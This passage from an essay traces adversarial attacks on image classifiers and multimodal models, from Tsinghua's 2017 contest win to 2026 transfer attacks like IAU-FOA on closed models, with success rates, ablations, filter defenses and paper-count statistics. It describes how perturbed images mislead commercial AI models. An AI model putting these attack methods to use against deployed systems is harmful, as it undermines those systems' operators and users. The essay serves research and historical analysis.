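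| Minimum rating | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 60.8% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
| 0.6 | 81.4% | 40.8% | 50.5% | 60.0% |
| 0.7 | 73.7% | 31.8% | 41.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 54.3% | 17.7% | 25.5% | 30.7% |

At the strictest of these cut-offs, the attack on GPT-5.4 succeeds less than a third as often as at 0.5. Many of its successes evidently convey the main subject and little else. Still, attacks don't pass the low cut-off by luck. An older method, Chain of Attack, had an average success rate of 0.1% on the six closed models in Jia and colleagues' tests. IAU-FOA's successes were also not limited to pairs of photographs that already resembled each other. On those models, the average CLIP similarity between the original photographs was 0.475 for successful pairs and 0.466 for failed ones.

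### The ensemble without the momentum

Neither of these attacks uses momentum. The algorithms published by Jia and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues both update the image with the sign of the current gradient, as I-FGSM does. Neither paper compares its attack with a momentum version, so it is unclear whether momentum would help. Random crops and altered copies of the image may already steady the update direction from one step to the next.

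The newer attacks still use ensembles, but combine the networks differently. TSAIL averaged the logits of its networks, which was possible because they all scored the same 1,000 classes. Image encoders have no common classes, and their feature lists can differ in length, so the newer attacks compute a loss for each encoder and add the losses together. Team FatFingers had preferred this method, called fusion in loss, for targeted attacks in the contest. Jia and colleagues also adjust the weight of each loss during the attack, though the exact weighting matters only moderately. In a test on 100 pairs, average success on the six older closed models was 80.0% with equal weights, 81.7% with random weights and 85.5% with adjusted weights.

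IAU-FOA extends the scale-invariance idea from 2019 by varying the image's brightness and color balance while generating the adversarial example. Removing these variations lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%, the largest drop from removing any one component.

### Why targeted examples now transfer

In 2017 the Tsinghua team's targeted examples did not transfer at the contest's perturbation sizes, and rarely transferred even at ε = 48. The 2026 attacks succeed against closed models on more than half of the images at ε = 16.

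The surrogates are one likely reason. A classifier trained on ImageNet only has to separate 1,000 classes, while an encoder trained on captions has to represent whatever people write about pictures. Many multimodal models use encoders of this kind, and some use CLIP itself. Closed models may use similar encoders, which would make the surrogates more like their targets than they appear, but outsiders cannot check because the companies do not disclose their encoders.

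The goal has also changed. In the contest, only the exact label counted. Attackers now try to match the target's features, which they can do partially, and the scoring accepts any description with roughly the right subject. An image that makes a model describe "a dog on a beach" can succeed even if the target shows a different breed, whereas ImageNet has separate labels for many breeds. The success rates of 2017 and 2026 therefore measure different things. The stricter cut-offs in Wang and colleagues' tests are closer to the contest's standard, but still easier to meet than matching one label in 1,000.

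The newer attacks also need far more computation per image. Jia and colleagues run five encoders on five altered copies for 300 iterations, or 7,500 gradients per image, compared with 80 to 100 for TSAIL's targeted entry. Wang and colleagues report an average of 109 seconds per image on a modern graphics processor, while the contest's limit was five seconds. Increasing the iterations from 100 to 300 raised IAU-FOA's average success from 69.5% to 85.5%, but increasing them to 500 brought no further gain.

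Neither paper includes an experiment that separates these causes, such as running the same attack with ordinary classifiers as surrogates. But the encoders alone cannot explain the results, because Chain of Attack almost never succeeded in Jia and colleagues' comparison, even with the same five surrogates and the same ε. What the attacker matches and how the image varies during the attack must also matter. When Wang and colleagues dropped the features from the encoders' intermediate layers, average success on five models fell from 81.4% to 62.8%.

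Simple filters still offer some protection. A median filter, which Yerkebulan Berdibekov had used in the contest, cut IAU-FOA's average success on the six older closed models from 85.5% to 60.5%. JPEG compression cut it only to 80.3%. These attacks did not account for the filters, so an attacker who expected one might succeed more often.

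## What the win did for adversarial machine learning in China

From 2019 to 2024, researchers in China published more English-language papers on adversarial machine learning than researchers in any other country. Among organizations, only the Chinese Academy of Sciences published more than Tsinghua. A Tsinghua team had won all three tracks of Google Brain's contest shortly before, but the evidence that the win contributed to this growth is weak. There is better evidence that it had smaller effects on a few researchers' work and on the methods that other groups adopted.

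The win's effects are also easy to confuse with those of the contest and of the methods the team entered. Google Brain's contest would have drawn people into the field whoever won it. MI-FGSM attacks would have transferred to other models just as well if TSAIL had finished second, as it nearly did in the non-targeted track.

### The group before the contest

Yinpeng Dong, the attack paper's first author, described how he entered the field in a 2026 interview with the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, *对话清华董胤蓬*. He was about to start his doctorate when he heard at a lab meeting that faint noise could cause an accurate image classifier to make serious mistakes. This shocked him because most people then assumed that neural networks worked somewhat like human brains. The group began work on adversarial examples in late 2016 or early 2017. Dong said the group was curious about how machine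 and human intelligence differ and did not at first think of the subject as a security problem.

The reference list in Dong and colleagues' attack paper supports these dates. It includes a June 2017 paper by Tianyu Pang, Chao Du and Jun Zhu on detecting adversarial examples, released a month before the contest opened, and an August 2017 paper in which Dong, Hang Su, Zhu and another colleague used adversarial examples to make networks easier to interpret. The August paper fits Dong's account of the group's motives.

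Alibaba Cloud's *Against the sample attack and defense Tsinghua University TSAIL team again won*, a rough English translation of a 2018 Chinese article, explains Pang's detection method, which did not involve denoising. Ordinary training rewards a network for giving the true class a high probability, but doesn't constrain how the network divides the rest among the other classes. Pang's group trained with a reversed label, which is zero for the true class and 1/(L − 1) for each of the other L − 1 classes. This encourages the network to divide the remaining probability evenly when the image is normal.

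To test an image, the detector removes the most probable class, rescales the other probabilities to add up to one, and calculates their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread. Suppose there are four classes and the network gives the top one a probability of 0.7. If the other three get 0.1 each, the entropy is 1.10, the highest possible value for three classes. If they get 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is only 0.29, and the detector would treat the image as suspicious. An attacker therefore has to produce a wrong label and make the remaining probabilities look normal.

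The group also had funding before the 2017 win. Dong and colleagues and Liao and colleagues acknowledge the same funders: the National Natural Science Foundation of China, Beijing's own science foundation, a Tsinghua institute for intelligent computing, and NVIDIA's program for university AI labs. Microsoft Research Asia and a joint institute of Tsinghua and Intel paid for part of the work. The national foundation awarded its five grants between 2013 and 2016, according to the years in the grant numbers.

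Intel took part in the research as well as providing money. Jianguo Li of Intel Labs China co-wrote the attack paper, while the defense paper has only Tsinghua authors. Dong worked with Li as an intern at Intel Labs China in 2017, according to Dong's older Tsinghua staff page. Dong was also an intern in NVIDIA's program from 2017 to 2020.

Alibaba Cloud also credits team members with an earlier contest win, the $500,000 first prize in Kaggle's Data Science Bowl 2017, and describes the lab's work on Bayesian machine learning, including the open-source library ZhuSuan. A lab with these resources would probably have published good papers on adversarial examples without entering the contest, so its later success is weak evidence that the win made a difference.

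### Where the team members went

Dong finished his bachelor's degree in July 2017, the month the contest opened. According to his Tsinghua University profile, *Yinpeng DONG*, he completed a doctorate under Zhu in 2022, stayed as a postdoctoral researcher, and became an assistant professor at Tsinghua's College of AI in February 2025. The profile lists efficient adversarial attacks first among his representative works.

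In the interview with DeepTech深科技, Dong divided his research into four phases and gave a reason for each change of subject.

| Years | Main subject | Reason Dong gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | Ways to make adversarial examples, defend against them and test defenses | Surprise that tiny changes could mislead accurate networks |
| 2020–2022 | Attacks on real face recognition and driving systems, and repairs | The basic algorithms had largely settled |
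| 2022–2024 | Language and multimodal models, especially harmful output | The arrival of large models |
| 2025–2026 | Agents that use tools, and risks such as deception and loss of control | An agent's mistakes may be irreversible |

In an edited interview, Dong didn't mention the contest when he explained how he entered the field or why his research subjects changed. The edit may have left something out, so the win could still have encouraged him to keep working on adversarial examples. But it didn't introduce him to them, and he said he later changed subjects because AI had changed.

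The group's later work has one clear connection to the contest. In 2023 the group developed the Common Weakness Attack, a new way of attacking several surrogates together, and found that such attacks still benefited from momentum. Dong told DeepTech深科技 that in about September 2023 the group tried the new attack on commercial multimodal models and succeeded within a few days. The group wanted to know whether very large models were robust in a way that smaller ones were not. Dong had expected them to be vulnerable because they still learn statistical patterns from data.

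Dong also said that researchers at Berkeley wrote to ask how the group had done it, and that OpenAI later used the group's attacks to test the robustness of its o1 model. Both claims about his influence are his own. DeepTech深科技 credits Dong's team with being the first to break GPT-4o, but OpenAI did not release that model until May 2024, so the team's September 2023 work must have been on an earlier one.

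Dong's best-known work on language models, a method called STAIR, has no visible connection with the contest. It trains a model to reason about whether a request is safe before answering, instead of refusing at once, to reduce the "alignment tax", the loss of general ability that safety training can cause. Dong said that the idea came from the slow reasoning of o1, which appeared in late 2024, and that the method makes responses slower. DeepTech深科技 writes that STAIR was used to align DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, but doesn't say that DeepSeek itself used it.

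Tianyu Pang moved further from adversarial machine learning. Sun (2026), in *Another Young Scientist Joins Tencent as Principal Scientist of Hunyuan*, reports that he left Sea AI Lab in Singapore to work on reinforcement learning with Tencent's Hunyuan model team. His recent papers listed in ML Anthology's *Pang, Tianyu* are mostly about how language models reason, but they include FOA, the 2025 adversarial attack on closed multimodal models.

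Jun Zhu and Hang Su kept working with Dong and younger doctoral students at Tsinghua on the robustness of large models. These careers show continuity within one research group from around the time of the contest. They are also the easiest to follow, because people who stay in a field keep publishing in it. A fair test of whether the win kept people in adversarial machine learning would have to include Fangzhou Liao and Ming Liang, who shared first authorship of the defense paper.

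### RealAI and Tsinghua's AI institute

In July 2018, nine months after the contest's final deadline, Tsinghua founded an institute for artificial intelligence. Boynton (2018) reported in *Tsinghua Uni Founds AI Research Institute Lead by CAS Academician* that Zhang Bo of the Chinese Academy of Sciences would lead it, and that the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Google's Jeff Dean would have committee roles. The institute was to study the basic theory of AI and how AI relates to other disciplines.

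The institute helped set up RealAI, an AI security company, in the same month. The 2018 article on Alibaba Cloud describes TSAIL as a team of this institute, which links the contest winners to the company but doesn't show that the win led to its founding. The university had been planning a large AI institute and could well have backed a security company even without the win, given how much China was using face recognition.

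In a job advertisement, RealAI (2025) says it sells security systems for large models and tools for detecting AI-generated forgeries. It works in government, finance, education and public security, and says it has hundreds of customers, including government ministries and state-owned companies.

Beijing's AI industry fund invested in RealAI in April 2024, according to Notrice (2024), *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing*. Two months later RealAI launched RealBelieve, which checks whether faces in a video stream are real and warns people about possible AI-generated material while they browse. Sun (2024), in *China’s RealAI Launches World’s First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool*, called it the first such product to work in real time.

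By August 2026 RealAI was working mainly on language models. Chief executive Tian Tian calls it an AI safety company in 北京青年报's *这个团队给AI大模型装“护栏* (2026), a short profile in a Beijing newspaper. The company has built models that attack other companies' language models to find weaknesses, and it sells "guardrails" meant to keep a model's output reliable and within the rules. Tian also hopes to develop safety products for robots.

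RealAI's combination of attack and defense resembles the contest, but security companies normally work this way. Knowledge of adversarial examples is useful for detecting forged faces, because a forger can alter an image to fool the detector. The win may also have helped RealAI impress early customers and investors. However, the company's account of its origins mentions Tsinghua's institute and not the contest, and most public information about its success comes from the company.

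### How Chinese media presented the win

The 2018 article on Alibaba Cloud presents the result as an international victory. It says TSAIL beat more than 100 teams, including ones from Stanford and Johns Hopkins, and calls the win an important step for the robustness and secure use of AI models. It doesn't mention that other researchers had already broken the winning denoiser.

The article mainly reported another TSAIL win, in August 2018 at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas. Six teams competed there in a live contest organized by GeekPwn, a Chinese security event. Each team had to alter assigned images so that an opponent's classifier gave a chosen wrong label, while protecting its own classifier. No team could see an opponent's model or test images on it. TSAIL relied mainly on momentum and an ensemble of models, as it had in 2017. The ensemble included Inception v4, ResNet and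 DenseNet. Targeted attacks of this kind had failed to transfer in the team's own 2017 tests, but the article gives neither the perturbation size nor the success rates, so it isn't clear how much had changed.

The article also describes two of the lab's defenses, both of which change how the classifier learns. One is Pang's reversed labels. The other is a newer method that gives each class its own cluster in the network's last layer and places the cluster centers as far apart as possible, so the centers for three classes form an equilateral triangle. HGD, which does not change how the classifier learns, is not among the defenses described. Less than a year after HGD won, the lab was evidently putting its effort into other defenses.

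The emphasis had shifted further by 2026. DeepTech深科技 introduces Dong with the momentum attack and says that Google, OpenAI and IBM list it as a benchmark algorithm. This probably refers to the software libraries; the winning team contributed the code to one of them. For his work on defense, DeepTech cites STAIR and does not mention HGD.

Chinese companies also took an interest. According to GeekPwn, its 2018 event drew competitors from Tencent, Alibaba, the University of Science and Technology of China and Tsinghua, as well as Facebook and Johns Hopkins. The team iyswim, which had finished second to TSAIL's defense in 2017, won the final, and TSAIL came third. Dong interned at Tencent's AI lab that summer. Pang later gave a talk to Alibaba's security department, and his slides, *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, use an example from the momentum attack paper to introduce the subject.

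GeekPwn's 2018 program had the same three tracks as Google Brain's contest, which suggests that the format caught on in China. But this is better evidence for the influence of Google Brain's contest than for that of Tsinghua's win. The companies that took part also had their own reasons to care about attacks on image classifiers.

### Counting papers

Chinese universities still published few papers at the top machine learning conferences in 2017. Mainland universities had 19 of the 678 papers accepted at NIPS that year, according to *NIPS 2017今天开启议程,谷歌科学家竟然组团去了450人,还都不是去玩的!*, a report by camel (2017) for the technology site Leiphone. Google had 45 and Carnegie Mellon had 32. Chinese machine learning as a whole soon grew from this low base, so Chinese work on adversarial examples would probably have increased even without the win.

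The best evidence on the years around the contest comes from *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022). The paper uses a map of science from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which groups papers that cite one another. Three of the map's clusters, with 6,154 papers in total, were largely research on robustness. The largest had 4,406 papers, and Toner and Acharya estimated from a sample that 96% of them were relevant, nearly all about adversarial examples.

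These clusters contained almost no papers before 2014. They grew slowly from around 2015, then rapidly from around 2017. The win came too late to explain that acceleration, because the final round closed in October 2017, when most papers published that year were already finished or well under way. From 2018 to 2020, output rose rapidly in both the United States and China, with the United States still clearly ahead. If the win had caused a special surge in China, growth in the two countries should have diverged, but Toner and Acharya describe no such difference.

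Toner and Acharya did find that China was much further behind the United States in interpretability research, which tries to explain how models reach their outputs, than in robustness research. The win may have drawn Chinese researchers to robustness, but so may China's strength in computer vision and the demand for secure face recognition. Toner and Acharya suggest that Europe's unusual interest in interpretability comes from a privacy law that may give people a right to an explanation, but they don't suggest a similar cause for China's interest in robustness.

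More recent figures come from *Adversarial machine learning*, published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of the same Georgetown center. The table covers English-language papers from 2019 to 2024. The last column gives each country's share of highly cited papers, which appear to be the most-cited tenth.

| Country | Papers | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of all papers | Share of highly cited papers |
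|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 105% | 27% | 32% |
| United States | 6,064 | −9% | 18% | 26% |
| India | 3,848 | 395% | 12% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 23% | 4% | 7% |
| Australia | 1,013 | 89% | 3% | 6% |
| Singapore | 641 | 119% | 2% | 4% |

These figures and the earlier ones do not together show that China overtook the United States at a particular moment. The Observatory's percentages imply about 33,000 papers in six years, so its definition is probably much broader than the one behind the three clusters, which contain 6,154 papers. Its figures also leave out papers in Chinese, and some papers lack author affiliations.

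China's output grew by 105% while America's declined. Output grew faster in Singapore and much faster in India, though neither had a comparable win in 2017. Chinese papers on autonomy, which includes self-driving technology and systems of cooperating machines, also grew faster, increasing by 268% over the same period, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

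Computer vision is perhaps the fairest comparison, since much of adversarial machine learning deals with images. OODA Loop, also citing the Observatory's data, reports that computer vision research grew by 121% worldwide between 2017 and 2022, while AI research as a whole more than doubled. That is about 17% a year, compared with about 15% a year for Chinese adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and one figure is worldwide. Still, it shows no unusual growth in the Chinese research that the win might explain.

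These numbers might not show a jump in 2018, because the Observatory's growth rates start from 2019. If Chinese output had doubled in the year after the win, the baseline would already include the increase. The earlier study is therefore more useful for timing, even though its definition of the field is narrower.

### Tsinghua's share

The Observatory's table for organizations lists 384 papers from Tsinghua, or 4.3% of China's total. Without them, China would still have published about 8,600, well ahead of the United States. The win could therefore explain China's lead only if it influenced researchers at many other institutions.

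The Chinese Academy of Sciences came first in adversarial machine learning, with 545 papers. It also ranks first for AI research overall in Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research*, with nearly 20,000 papers from 2017 to 2022. An institution's rank in adversarial machine learning therefore seems to depend heavily on its size. Eight of the other nine organizations in the top ten are also Chinese, which also suggests that the field expanded broadly rather than spreading from a single lab.

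Tsinghua stands out more for how often others cite its work. It has 89 of the highly cited papers, more than any other organization, and they make up 23% of its output in the field, compared with 16% for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 12% for China and 14% for the United States. The momentum attack may have contributed by drawing attention to the group's later work, but the 2018 conference paper itself falls outside the period. Peking University had no such win and comes close at 22%, so a strong computer science department may be enough to explain Tsinghua's record.

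Tsinghua is also prominent in AI safety more generally. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* ranks it second in the world for 2019 to 2024, behind Carnegie Mellon, with 588 papers to 646. The Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, though, found that Chinese organizations may be less prominent in AI safety than in other parts of AI. The Observatory defines safety very broadly, and its figures don't separate Zhu's group from the rest of the university. Adversarial robustness may account for a good part of Tsinghua's safety papers, but the published totals don't show how much.

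### Did the win push researchers towards image attacks?

The contest rewarded programs that changed photographs, so it could have encouraged Chinese researchers to concentrate on images rather than other inputs such as text and speech. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that from 2017 to 2022, Chinese researchers seemed to focus more on computer vision than American researchers did, while Americans had a slight lead in language processing.

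This preference covers all of AI, so it can hardly have come from one contest. Adversarial machine learning was also mainly about images before TSAIL entered the field. The two most-cited papers in Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters are the early studies by Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues, which both the contest's organizers and the Tsinghua team built on. Images are also convenient to start with. As Dong explained to DeepTech深科技, pixel values can change by small amounts, so ordinary optimization works well, whereas text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker has to search for replacements.

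By 2018, the Tsinghua lab's security research covered video and text as well as photographs, according to Alibaba Cloud. Pang's slides for Alibaba include examples from language, graphs, audio and reinforcement learning. Dong's group moved to physical objects and then to language models and agents, as did much of the field.

It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the win gave transfer attacks a great deal of publicity. These attacks became a large subfield whose standard tests still use the momentum rule. Attack papers were already more common than defense papers worldwide. Pang quoted counts from a list kept by Nicholas Carlini, in which 961 titles contained "attack" and 332 contained "defense" or "defend". Because the list covers the whole world, it can't show whether the imbalance was greater in China or whether TSAIL's success added to it.

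### Would the field have grown anyway?

The strongest evidence that the contest entry mattered is that other Chinese groups built on it. In 2019, Jiadong Lin and colleagues, several of them also at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, added Nesterov momentum to the attack, MI-FGSM. Variance tuning, which also builds directly on MI-FGSM, came from the same university. Huazhong University had 49 of the Emerging Technology Observatory's highly cited papers, more than Peking University.

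This influence came mainly from the algorithm itself. Researchers adopted momentum because it worked and was easy to add. First place probably helped them notice it, and it made the attack a strong candidate for the standard baseline. HGD also won first place, by a larger margin, but few people built on it once other researchers had broken it, so a high rank was evidently not enough for lasting influence if the method stopped working.

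The win plausibly helped the students too. Dong and Pang were beginning their doctorates when they won a contest run by some of the best-known researchers in the field. A success like that makes it easier to stay with a subject, get internships and recruit younger students. Dong's place at Tencent in 2018 and the group's repeated entries in later contests are consistent with this, but they could also be explained by the group's skill alone, and Dong does not give the win a special role in his own account.

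If TSAIL had never entered, China's total for 2019 to 2024 would probably have been much the same, though the standard transfer attack might well have come from elsewhere under a different name. The subject was growing quickly worldwide before the results came out. Chinese AI research was also growing quickly in almost every area, and companies were installing face recognition systems that an attacker might want to fool. The Tsinghua group already had public funding, and there is no record of a grant program started because of the contest.

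The most useful data for testing whether the win had a national effect would be yearly counts of robustness papers by country from about 2014, with the same definition of robustness throughout. Interpretability could serve as a comparison, since Chinese work on it benefited from the same general growth but had no similar victory. A sudden rise in Chinese robustness papers in 2018 and 2019, with no matching rise in Chinese interpretability papers or American robustness papers, would support a national effect. It would not be conclusive, because demand from face recognition companies could have produced the same pattern.

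Grant applications and interviews would be better evidence of motives than paper counts. Applications to the national science foundation from 2018 onwards might cite the contest as a reason to fund the subject, and RealAI's founders could say whether the result influenced their decision to start the company. It would also help to know why the Chinese teams in GeekPwn's 2018 contest entered. Some may have been following Tsinghua's lead, while others may already have been working on adversarial examples, as the Tsinghua group had been before its first contest.
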